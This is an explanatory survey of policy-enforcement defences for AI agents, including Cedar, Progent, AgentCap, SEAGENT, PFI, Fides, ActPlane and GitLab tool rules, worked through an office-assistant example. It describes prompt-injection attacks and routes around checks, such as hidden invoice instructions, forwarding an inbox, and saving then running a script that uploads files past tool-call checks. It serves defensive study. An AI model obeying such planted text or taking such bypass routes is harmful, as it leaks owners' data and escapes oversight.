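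AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how a rule gets from an administrator's head to the gateway:

1. The administrator describes the rule in ordinary English or writes it in Cedar.
2. If the description is in English, a language model translates it into Cedar.
3. Software builds a schema from the tools' MCP descriptions and checks that the policy refers to real tools and arguments.
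4. An analyser translates the policy into a formula and looks for signs of a mistake.
5. When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, the analyser checks them together and rejects the set if it finds an error.

AWS illustrates the analysis with an online shop:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A policy that can never apply | It permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum |
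| A policy that always applies | It permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 |
| A policy that another one cancels | It permits Gold customers' refunds under $100, but a second policy forbids their refunds under $500 |
| An edit that widens access | An exception for limited editions now applies only to orders of more than 200 items |

The last mistake is the easiest to miss. The original policy permitted discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then added a quantity condition to the exception. The exception now covers fewer orders, so the policy permits discounts on more of them, even though adding a condition looks like a tightening. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the original policy would have refused.

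The gateway also uses Cedar to work out which tools the current policies would always deny, and leaves them off the list the agent receives. This should prevent some of the failures in ToolPrivBench, where agents chose powerful tools simply because they were available. The gateway wouldn't hide the office assistant's email tool, since the firm's policies permit some emails.

AWS reports that the checks make the language model's translations much more accurate, but gives no figures. The checks can find a malformed rule, but they would not detect that the model wrote $5,000 instead of $500, because a limit of $5,000 is consistent.

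### How a solver compares two policies

Cedar's analyser and Progent both compare policies with an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula about things like numbers and text and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The solver can cover every possible request without trying each one.

Progent needs the comparison because the model that updates its rules may have read an attacker's text. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* narrows the old one if

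*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

which includes the case where nothing changes. Shi and colleagues treat every other update as an expansion, so a policy that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval.

For each tool, Progent builds a formula Φ*ₚ(v)*, which is true if policy *P* allows a call with the arguments *v*. This requires that no forbid rule matches and that at least one allow rule does. Progent then checks whether every call that the new policy allows was already allowed, which amounts to looking for arguments that satisfy

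Φ*ₚ′(v)* and not Φ*ₚ(v)*.

If any exist, the update is an expansion. If the solver proves that there are none for any tool, it is a narrowing.

Suppose the current policy lets the assistant email any address on the supplier list. One proposed update allows only the paper supplier's listed address. The solver finds no address that this update would newly allow, so Progent applies it automatically. Another update also concerns only the paper supplier, but allows every address that ends in its domain name. The solver can find an address at that domain that isn't on the list, so Progent requires approval.

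In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes expanding the policy with tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name. A later message contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model follows it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver classifies this as an expansion too.

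The solver can prove that an update would expand the agent's powers, but it can't tell whether the expansion is useful or malicious, so a person or some other rule still has to decide whether to allow it. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates expanded the agent's powers, so a person would have had few decisions to make.

Cedar's analyser can also show a policy's author a request that two versions of the policy treat differently. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do application where everyone may create lists and view their own, except that interns may not create any. Someone replaces these two rules with a single rule meant to do the same. The solver finds an intern who could view his own lists under the old rules but not under the new one. In tests on three applications, translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to check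 every edit.

### AgentCap's analysis of licences

AgentCap's analyser checks for conflicts within a single policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed it to find mistakes that either let an agent obtain dangerous combinations or make legitimate tasks impossible.

The analyser first works out which licences an agent may hold at the same time. It then looks for pairs of licences that would let the agent read sensitive data and send it outside. Finally, it checks whether the agent could obtain all the licences for each workflow, which is a list of the powers a legitimate task needs.

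Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried the analyser on a customer service policy with eight licences, which they call capabilities. It found that the policy prohibited six of the 28 possible pairs of capabilities, and that none of the other 22 combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out.

It also found that no agent could ever obtain the delete_customer licence, because two rules about it contradicted each other. One required the agent to hold another licence first, and the other barred the combination this required. For example, a policy might require a licence to read a customer's record before deleting it, but also forbid holding the reading and deleting licences together. Each rule makes sense alone, and a reviewer could easily approve both. The mistake would not help an attacker, but staff might switch off the checks to get their job done if the tool never worked.

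The banking policy had a similar fault. After Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected it, the analyser checked all 55 pairs among 11 licences and found nine prohibited pairs, no route for leaking data and no impossible workflow.

Checking pairs has limits, as Schneider and colleagues' example of the three network zones showed. AgentCap handles larger combinations by turning a ban on combining three groups of licences into a ban on combining any two of them. This is safe but can be too strict. AWS and SANS advise against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, contact with untrusted material and a way to communicate externally. An office assistant may well need two of these, which a ban on every pair would prevent.

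The analysis also concerns licences that an agent holds at the same time, whereas the firm's third email rule concerns what the assistant has already read. If an expired licence no longer counts as held, the assistant could read the freelancer's invoice, wait for the licence that allowed this to expire, and then obtain one for email while her address is still in its context.

### Whether a policy says what its author meant

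AWS's introduction to Cedar policies contains a mistake that none of these checks would find. The requirement is that refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts below $500, so it forbids a refund of exactly $500. They would miss it because the policy is valid, allows some refunds and refuses others, and contains no contradictions. An analyser can compare the policy with another policy, but not with a requirement written in English.

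A deliberate rule can also look like a mistake. AWS's *policy integration*, a code example, includes an emergency policy that forbids all refunds. This is a good use of Cedar's precedence, since one new policy stops the tool without any edits to the others. But it also overrides every policy that permits refunds. The analyser reports this kind of conflict, and only someone who knows about the emergency can tell that it is intentional.

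The facts that a policy uses can be wrong too. A solver can prove that the firm never sends an email without approval when `recipient_is_external` is true. But if the software treats everyone in the address book as internal, and the firm's external accountant is in the address book, an email to the accountant could still go out without approval. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their tools "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source or an over-permissive policy".

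Concrete cases are probably the best way to uncover such mistakes, because an owner who can't read Cedar can still judge whether a particular email should go out. The firm could describe a few dozen emails and payments, have the owner mark the right outcome for each, and run them against the policy after every change. One useful case would be the email to the accountant, which the firm's third rule denies even though an accountant may well need the freelancer's invoice, including the address. A solver couldn't tell the owner that the rule should make an exception for the accountant, but she might decide that it should after seeing this case.

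## Rules that cover several calls in sequence

The firm's third email rule denies email once the assistant has read personal data, so it depends on an earlier call. Most of the firm's other rules check one call at a time. In autonomous mode, they let the assistant check the bank balance and email a listed supplier, so it can email the balance to the paper supplier, who could use the figure when negotiating prices. The reachability model can find this combination in advance, but something still has to block it while the assistant works.

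A rule that checks only the current call could stop this sequence only by denying the balance check or the email, and it would then deny the same call in every harmless sequence too. Searching the email for the balance doesn't help much, because the model could round the figure, write it in words or just mention that the firm is short of cash. The software therefore has to record something about earlier calls, such as which tools ran, how sensitive their data was, how information moved between them, or where each piece of data came from.

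### Forbidden pairs and orders

Acharya and Gupta propose a composition policy, which assigns an effect to every ordered pair of tools:

*ρ* : *T* × *T* → {allow, deny, audit}

For tools *s* and *t*, *ρ*(*s*, *t*) determines whether the agent may call *t* after *s* in the same session. The firm would deny email after a balance check but allow the reverse order, because an email can't contain a balance that the assistant looks up after sending it. "After" has to mean at any later point, because if the rule covered only the next call, an attacker could evade it by having the assistant read another invoice in between.

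Their framework also includes a monitor that can enforce such a rule. The monitor has a set of states, a rule for moving between them, and a decision for each combination of state and call. For the balance, it needs two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the assistant checks the balance, and blocks every email from then on. A similar monitor with a state for each total paid so far could stop the assistant from emptying the account through a long series of €1,000 payments.

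Pair rules become hard to manage as the number of tools grows. An agent with 40 tools needs 1,600 entries, and no entry can cover a danger that arises only when three tools are combined. Acharya and Gupta haven't implemented the framework, so there is no evidence of how much ordinary work such rules would block.

AgentCap, the licence system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, bans combinations of licences instead of sequences of calls. The policy's author sorts licences into groups and lists the groups whose licences an agent may not hold together. If the firm bans balance licences together with email licences, AgentCap refuses an email licence while the assistant holds a balance licence in the same session. In a controlled test, AgentCap blocked both forbidden combinations, and each check took less than a millionth of a second.

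The ban applies in both directions, so the assistant can't check the balance while it holds an unused email licence. As in the example of the freelancer's address, the ban lapses when the first licence expires, even though the balance is still in the model's context.

### Merging the tools' policies

The Most Restrictive Set algorithm, which Schneider and colleagues published in July 2026, runs before the agent starts. The agent requests all the tools for a session, and the algorithm either merges the tools' policies into one that covers the whole session or refuses the request.

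Each tool's policy has six parts:

- security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny;
- the most sensitive class of data the tool handles, which is Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted;
- whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation;
- the direction in which the tool moves data;
- the network zones where it may run;
- the longest session it permits.

The merge takes the strictest value of each limit. If tool *i* has sensitivity *C*ᵢ, permitted zones *Z*ᵢ and maximum session length *τ*ᵢ, the session gets

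*C* = max *C*ᵢ, *Z* = ∩ *Z*ᵢ and *τ* = min *τ*ᵢ.

Each security control likewise takes its strictest setting, and one tool's ban on sending data outside applies to the whole session. The algorithm rejects the session if no network zone is open to every tool, or if the session combines Confidential or Restricted data with a tool that sends data outside.

The algorithm has two variants. The clearance variant, which is the default, also requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The taint variant drops this requirement but keeps the other checks, so a tool meant for Internal data may handle Confidential data as long as the result counts as Confidential too.

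To see a merge, suppose the firm gives the assistant's tools the policies that Schneider and colleagues wrote for similar ones:

| Tool | Sensitivity | Sends data outside? | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Confidential | No | 48 hours |
| Check the balance | Confidential | No | 24 hours |
| Set calendar reminders | Internal | No | 48 hours |
| Send email | Internal | Yes | 48 hours |

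The assistant first requests two tools, and the firm then tries adding the others:

| Tools requested | Merged sensitivity | Merged session length | Clearance variant | Taint variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and balance | Confidential | 24 hours | Accept | Accept |
| The same, plus calendar | Confidential | 24 hours | Refuse | Accept |
| The same, plus email | Confidential | 24 hours | Refuse | Refuse |

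The clearance variant blocks the calendar tool because it is cleared only for Internal data. Both variants block the last session because it combines Confidential data with a tool that sends data outside.

Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy, because another value can't lower a maximum or raise a minimum, and another set can't enlarge an intersection. A reviewer who has already approved a set of tools therefore only has to consider what a new one changes. But no extra tool can make a refused session acceptable, not even one that removes the balance from every draft email. The merge also ignores the order of calls, so it refuses a session in which the assistant would send its emails before checking the balance.

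Schneider and colleagues applied the algorithm to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and tried every pair and triple of policies:

| Combinations refused | Clearance variant | Taint variant |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

By the same arithmetic, the clearance variant would accept only 16 of the 1,820 possible sets of four. The study didn't run any agents on tasks or any attacks, so these figures don't measure security or usefulness. However, the email policy in this catalogue is incompatible with all 15 others under both variants, so an office assistant with these policies could send email or use its other tools, but not both.

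The merge has to treat each tool as if it always opens the most sensitive data it can reach, so the invoice tool counts as Confidential even when it opens only a public price list. A second phase therefore tracks the data that the agent actually reads. Each file or record has its own label, and the session's sensitivity rises to the highest label read so far. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then salary data that must stay inside the company. When the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

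The two phases don't fit together well. According to the published catalogue, the first phase would have refused that session before it began, because the session combines Confidential tools with one that sends data outside. It would also have refused the harmless example, in which an agent reads only public data and posts a summary to Slack. The second phase has a gap too, because its printed checks depend on a separate flag that marks data as forbidden to leave. A Confidential file without that flag would raise the session's sensitivity but wouldn't stop a later upload.

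### Path rules in SEAGENT

SEAGENT, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, uses a graph to record how information moves between users, agents, tool calls and document collections. When an agent calls a tool, SEAGENT draws an arrow from the agent to the call, and when the result comes back, it draws one from the call to the agent. It also draws an arrow for each message between two agents.

Every tool has five labels:

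| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | Local, external or physical things |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Integrity of its results | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of its results | General or personal |

Agents have an integrity label, and document collections have labels for integrity and privacy. One rule, which stops an agent from emailing private data, has three lines:

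| Line of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Goal deny` | Block the call if the other two lines match |
| `Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:send_email` | A path leads from any tool, which the rule calls A, to the email tool |
| `Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND A.sensitivity=="HIGH"` | Tool A returns personal data and is highly sensitive |

The star in the second line stands for whatever lies between the two tools.

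If the firm gives the balance tool these two labels, the rule stops the assistant from emailing the balance to the supplier. The balance check creates a path from the bank to the assistant, and the proposed email would extend it to the email tool. SEAGENT matches that path to the rule and blocks the call before the email goes out. The rule would also apply if the assistant passed the figure to a second agent that sent the email, because the star covers that agent too. A similar rule stops the smart-lock attack by denying any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity.

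In tests, no attack on SEAGENT succeeded. Ji and colleagues compared it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, the defence that separates tools under a central planner:

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all environments | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in tool results | 7.19–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in retrieved documents | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–54.55% | 0% |

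The ranges reflect different types of harm and, for IsolateGPT, whether the planted text reached the planner or a separate tool. No large benchmark existed for attacks between agents, so Ji and colleagues showed their defence against them only in a case study.

The zeros depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues ask how SEAGENT performs "given proper labels", and they had a language model label the tools and people then correct the labels. A firm that keeps adding tools will probably mislabel some, and SEAGENT allows any call that no rule matches. If someone labels the invoice reader as trusted, for example, the rule against acting on outside material no longer applies to invoices. The email rule also suits the test unusually well, because the attacker in InjecAgent's data-theft cases always sends the data through Gmail. A real attacker could choose another outgoing tool that the rule doesn't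 name.

To measure how much SEAGENT interferes with ordinary work, Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, with 52 tools and 214 tasks. SEAGENT got slightly more tool calls right than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but fewer on tasks with two. It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or make an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing these false alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let an attacker's text through.

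Another of SEAGENT's rules would cause much more trouble for the office assistant. It denies sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered outside material. Invoices come from outside and payments are sensitive, so the rule would block every legitimate payment as well as the forged one.

### Tracking where data came from

A path rule covers everything the assistant does after reading an invoice, whether or not the invoice affected those actions. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to the data. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it.

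Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the defence by Kim and colleagues, mainly protects integrity. It splits the agent in two. A trusted agent plans the work and has full access to the tools, but it reads untrusted text only with the user's approval. An untrusted agent reads that text but has few or no powers.

When the assistant opens the March invoice, PFI stores the text and gives the trusted agent only a reference, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for the account number and the amount, and receives two more references, #DATA1 and #DATA2. It then calls the payment tool with those references, and PFI substitutes the real values. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the bank balance, that instruction never reaches the trusted agent, which is the one able to carry it out.

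The account number could still be forged. PFI therefore alerts the user whenever untrusted data would enter an operation that the untrusted agent may not perform itself. The alert shows the value, its source and its intended use. PFI also requires the user's approval before the trusted agent follows untrusted text as instructions, as it would have to if the user said, "Do what the supplier's email asks."

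Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo and on file-management tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench. They added attacks that supply false data without any instructions. Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes without any attack succeeding:

| Agent | AgentDojo | AgentBench file tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.37% | 0% |
| IsolateGPT | About 10% | About 10% |
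| f-secure, which also uses references | 40.21% | 10.53% |
| PFI | 61.86% | 68.42% |

No attack on PFI succeeded in tests with four models from 2024, but an attack counted as a failure as soon as PFI raised an alert, because the user might then refuse. If the user approved the forged account number, the money would still go to the thief.

PFI also makes the agent less capable and more expensive. Not counting attacks, the unprotected agent completed 81.44% of the AgentDojo tasks, about 20 percentage points more than the agent with PFI. Most of the lost tasks failed because the trusted agent mishandled the references, for example by using one that didn't exist. Newer models might make fewer such mistakes. PFI raised the cost of running the agent by 88% on AgentDojo and 277% on the file tasks.

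CaMeL divides the work in a similar way. One model makes the plan, and a second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeL's mistake over the daughter's house access shows that a fixed plan isn't enough, because an attacker can still corrupt an argument in a call. Ji and colleagues report no response from CaMeL's developers and don't mention any rule in their test about where an identity number may come from. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count CaMeL among the systems that use labels and records of where data came from, so such a rule might have stopped the attack. The test is therefore weaker evidence against CaMeL as a whole than against relying on a fixed plan alone.

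*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that protects both confidentiality and integrity. Fides gives every piece of data a label and defines how labels combine. One kind of confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result.

Suppose the owner, the bookkeeper and the paper supplier may all read the March invoice, but only the owner and the bookkeeper may know the bank balance. For a message based on both, the permitted readers are

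{owner, bookkeeper, supplier} ∩ {owner, bookkeeper} = {owner, bookkeeper}.

The firm can then allow an email only if its recipient is on the list. The assistant could send the message to the bookkeeper but not to the supplier, whereas SEAGENT's email rule would block both emails.

The label on the model's context is harder to handle, because once the balance enters the context, any later email might depend on it. Every later email therefore gets the same short list of permitted readers. Fides avoids this by checking whether a result would make the context's label stricter and, if so, hiding it in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the task requires information from the contents, a separate model without tools reads them and must answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no.

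With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues found that it completed on average 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, than a basic agent under strict policy checks. With the checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded again. The policy checks therefore block the attacks, and the variables help the agent keep working under strict rules.

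### When restrictions accumulate

The main objection to all these methods is that they block more and more legitimate work as a session goes on. Labels usually only get stricter, so an assistant that has read one confidential record in the morning may be unable to email any supplier in the afternoon. The table shows what each method does when the assistant emails the supplier a harmless question about a delivery, either after or before a balance check:

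| Method | Balance check, then harmless email | Harmless email, then balance check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden order | Denies the email | Allows both |
| AgentCap's ban on combinations | Denies the email until the balance licence expires | Denies the balance check while an email licence is still valid |
| Most Restrictive Set | Refuses the session | Refuses the session |
| SEAGENT's email rule | Denies the email | Allows both |
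| Fides with lists of readers | Allows the email if the balance stays in a variable | Allows both |

Schneider and colleagues accept that their algorithm will sometimes be too strict. They argue that a firm can notice a blocked task and correct the policy, but can't undo a leak. Their system helps by naming the control that caused each refusal. This is a good argument for protecting salary data, but it assumes that people will correct the policy rather than switch the system off. They may switch it off, especially if it rejects nearly every combination of tools they try.

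They also suggest splitting long jobs into shorter sessions. The firm could check the balance in one session and write to suppliers in another. But if the first session passes a summary to the second, the summary's label has to go with it. The algorithm accepts a starting label for this purpose. Without one, it treats the incoming data as Public, and the split would then remove the protection.

SEAGENT resets its state once the work on each user request ends. It has to clear both the graph and the model's context. If the graph remained, an earlier web search could block a later, unrelated task. Clearing only the graph could leave a malicious instruction from that search in the context with no record of its source.

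Some requests depend on earlier ones, so SEAGENT stores past requests and tool results. For each new request, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAGENT restores their text and their arrows in the graph. After finishing a request to check the balance, the assistant could email a supplier about a delivery. If it needed the balance for the email, SEAGENT would restore the old path and block the message.

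Resetting reduces accuracy when the model selects the wrong entries. On API-Bank with this memory switched on, SEAGENT got 68.29% of tool calls right on average, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. The gap was much wider on tasks with two tools, where SEAGENT got 50.00% right and the unprotected agent got 74.39%. Ji and colleagues fairly call the average difference modest, but the two-tool gap matters because an office assistant often needs two tools for one job.

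Another way to relax a restriction is declassification, in which trusted software releases a limited part of the protected data. For example, the firm could withhold the balance and give the assistant a tool that reports only whether the account can cover a particular payment. Fides uses its fixed answer formats in this way, because a yes or no reveals little and can't contain an instruction.

Several small releases of information can together reveal a whole balance. If the assistant can choose the amount it asks about, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find any balance below €1 million to the nearest euro, because each answer halves the range of possible balances and 2²⁰ is just over a million. The firm should therefore limit the number of questions or allow them only for real invoices. An answer in a fixed format can also be false. If an attacker alters an invoice, the model that reads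 it may accurately extract the altered amount.

The last option is to ask a person. SEAGENT's rules can require this instead of denying the call, which would let the office assistant pay invoices again. The prompt includes the path that triggered the rule and an explanation of the risk. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. At that rate, an assistant using PFI for 30 such tasks a day would still interrupt the owner about 45 times.

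Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the knowledge to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience. The Claude Code testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that this weakness is serious. PFI lets users choose to trust a source permanently, which reduces interruptions but can make a careless answer permanent. For the March invoice, the alert would show the owner the account number and that it came from the invoice, but she would have to check the number against the supplier list herself. Software can do this check more reliably, as AgentCap does, and the firm could then ask her only about payees who aren't on the list.

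## Where rules are enforced and who writes them

A rule can stop an action only if the action passes through the software that checks the rule. Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to send invoices to outsiders, but has also given it a command tool for tidying up files. Software could apply the rule in five places:

| Where the check happens | What it can examine | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
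| The list of tools shown to the model | Which tools the agent has | Misuse of the tools that remain |
| The tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Whatever a program does once the call has started it |
| A gateway in front of MCP servers | Calls from every agent connected through it | Built-in tools and direct connections |
| The operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The meaning of a request, and changes inside remote services |
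| The service that holds the data | Every request it receives, by any route | The reason for a request, and what happens to the data afterwards |

### From the tool list to the bank

Hiding the email tool from the agent would remove one way of sending invoices out. GitLab hides any tool that an administrator sets to Always Deny. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which sorts each session into one of six task types and shows the model only the tools for that type. For a summarising task, this removed 73% of the tools.

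On AgentDojo, however, AgentWarden reduced attack success only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the attacks arriving in tool results, whereas AgentWarden controls tool calls. That explanation is incomplete, because most of the attackers' goals also require a tool call. A more likely explanation is that the attacks used ordinary tools, such as email and payments, that the agent needed for its work. In another test, a model tried to open a local file with the tool for fetching web pages, and only a check on the call's arguments stopped it.

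Checks on tool calls can examine arguments, but they have to cover every tool. A developer can build Progent into the agent with a few lines of code, or a user can leave the agent unchanged and route its model and MCP connections through Progent. The second way is easier, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect tools built into the agent.

A gateway in front of MCP servers lets a firm apply one set of rules to many agents without relying on the people who build them to include the check. But it has the same weakness. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have to assume that an attacker can't bypass AgentCap's gateway, though a command tool with its own network access might. Sidik and Rokach found a similar problem with DeepAgents, a toolkit for building agents. Its local command feature listed real files on the host machine without sending any tool call through their checking software.

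The service that the assistant calls, such as a bank, receives every request, whatever route it took. If the bank itself enforces the €1,000 limit, the limit holds even when the assistant gets around all the firm's own checks. But the bank can't tell whether the owner wanted a particular payment. Similarly, the firm's file server has to let the assistant read invoices, and it can't control where they go next.

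### What a launched program does next

The assistant could send out the invoices in two innocent-looking steps. First, it saves a script called `tidy_up`, which moves old invoices into a folder and uploads copies to an outside website. Then it runs `tidy_up` with the command tool. The operating system starts the script, and the script starts a separate upload program.

Only saving the script and running it are tool calls. The script does the upload as an ordinary program, so a rule on tool calls never applies to the upload. A checker could read the script when the assistant saves it, but the script might be hard to interpret or might download its harmful part later.

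In *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small helper agent reads each command and any scripts it refers to, and tries to predict which permissions they need before the main agent runs the command. This should catch a plain script like `tidy_up`, but the helper could misread a disguised one.

### ActPlane

A more dependable method is to watch the programs as they run. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's core. ActPlane runs a check whenever the agent, or any program it has started, launches another program, opens or changes a file, or connects to a network.

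Each rule connects a source to a target. One of their examples, from a real software project, requires a coding agent to test its work before committing it, which means saving it as a new version:

| Part of the rule | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source | The agent and the programs it starts |
| Target | Running the commit command |
| Effect | Kill the process |
| History condition | Unless the tests have passed since the last change to the code |
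| Reason | A message telling the agent to run the tests |

The history condition depends on order, so a test run before the latest change doesn't count. Besides "kill", a rule can use "block", which stops an action before it happens, or "notify", which only sends the agent a message. "Kill" takes effect after the action, so "block" is safer for anything the firm can't undo.

ActPlane also tracks information with labels. If the firm labels its invoice folder, any program that reads an invoice gets the label and passes it on to the files it writes and the programs it starts. When the upload program in `tidy_up` tries to connect to the outside website, ActPlane can block the connection. The rule would need an exception for the bank, or the assistant couldn't pay a bill after reading it. If the model runs on another company's servers, the rule would also need an exception for those servers, or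 the assistant couldn't reach the model after reading the first invoice.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they prepared two runs that complied and three that broke it, either directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A violation counted as handled correctly if the agent then changed course and complied:

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, out of 76 |
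|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| Fides | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The first three systems caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without. Agents complied after 97.7% of detections when they received an explanation, but after only 31.4% when they received a bare refusal. However, ActPlane mishandled 18 compliant runs with explanations and only one without. In 17 of the 18, the rule was too broad.

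Zheng and colleagues built this benchmark around indirect routes because earlier benchmarks had neglected them. The results show that ActPlane covers those routes much better than checks on tool calls do, but they don't show how often agents take them in ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues also let a model revise the rules behind the 28 failures, after which 26 of those runs had the correct outcome. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the model had seen evidence from the same runs.

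ActPlane adds little running time. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a service, such as an edit to a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely.

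Operating-system checks can't replace the others. A rule against running the usual commit program doesn't match a home-made program that does the same thing. ActPlane can detect that the assistant has connected to the bank, but it doesn't examine the payment's amount or recipient. The firm would still need to check the payment call or have the bank do so.

### GitLab's exception for automated runners

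Rules can also fail to apply because a product runs its agents in several places. GitLab can run flows, which are automated agent workflows, on its runners, the machines that automatically carry out jobs such as testing new code. Its documentation lists as a known issue that the settings Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny have no effect on flows that run there. The issue affects two of GitLab's own standard flows, Duo Developer and Duo Code Review.

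An "ask" rule would be hard to apply in a runner because nobody may be watching to answer it, but a "deny" rule doesn't need an answer. An administrator who has denied a tool could easily assume that no agent can use it. Another version of GitLab's page would encourage this mistake because it describes the feature as covering flows and omits the exception. An issue in GitLab's own tracker, *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, reports a similar gap for sessions started from the command line or an editor's chat window.

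Flows in runners have other limits. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, they use a special identity with limited access, run in a temporary environment, and by default can connect only to GitLab. These limits may prevent serious harm, but they don't reproduce the administrator's choices for each tool. The tool rules are still in beta, so their coverage may change. For now, an administrator should test the coverage by denying a harmless tool and then trying to use it everywhere the company's agents run.

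### Administrators

Even with complete coverage, the software can only apply the rules it has, and their quality depends on who writes them. Administrators know what their organisation never wants to happen, but they often can't know the details of a particular job. Zheng and colleagues studied 2,116 statements in the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. About 64% of the statements told the agent what to do or avoid. Of the instructions that software could check by observing the system, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, a checker can't enforce "run the full test suite" until someone specifies the command.

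A mistake in an administrator's policy applies to every task until someone notices it. Some attacks got through AgentCap because the policy left an argument unprotected or a field unlabelled. But a prompt injection can't change a fixed policy if the agent can't edit it. GitLab limits the damage from mistakes at the project level by letting the people in charge of a project make a group's rules stricter but not looser.

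### Skill developers

The developer of a skill knows what it is supposed to do. In SkillGuard, each skill therefore comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs, much as an Android app declares its permissions. When the skill leads the agent to call a tool, SkillGuard identifies which permission the call requires and checks it against the manifest, the workspace's defaults and the user's earlier approvals. For sensitive permissions, the user can approve the action once or for the session, or refuse it.

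If a developer declares too few permissions, the skill stops working or keeps asking the user for more, but an attacker who takes control of the skill can use any permissions it doesn't need. A dishonest developer can declare every permission an attack needs and hope that nobody objects.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard against malicious instructions planted in skill files. The attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill's purpose, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The many attacks that still worked suggest that the declared permissions were often too broad. Pan and colleagues call for narrower ones, such as lists of permitted values for high-risk permissions.

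Someone other than the developer could check whether a skill does more than it should. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, test skills against specific user requests. They look at sensitive actions, such as reading private data or running commands, and call an action *a* over-privileged if

the request doesn't authorize *a*, or the task still succeeds without *a*.

SkillScope tests the second condition by removing the action and rerunning the skill, as a rough practical substitute for the unknown set *T(q)*. The first condition also covers a break-in the task can't succeed without, which Ji and colleagues' stricter definition of escalation could miss.

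Wu and colleagues found a skill that was meant to record and chart periods of concentrated work. It also included instructions for the agent to collect the user's command history and network settings and send them to an outside recipient. SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. The true share is uncertain because Wu and colleagues measured SkillScope's accuracy on a sample in which half the skills were over-privileged, and false alarms make up a larger part of the findings when most skills are harmless.

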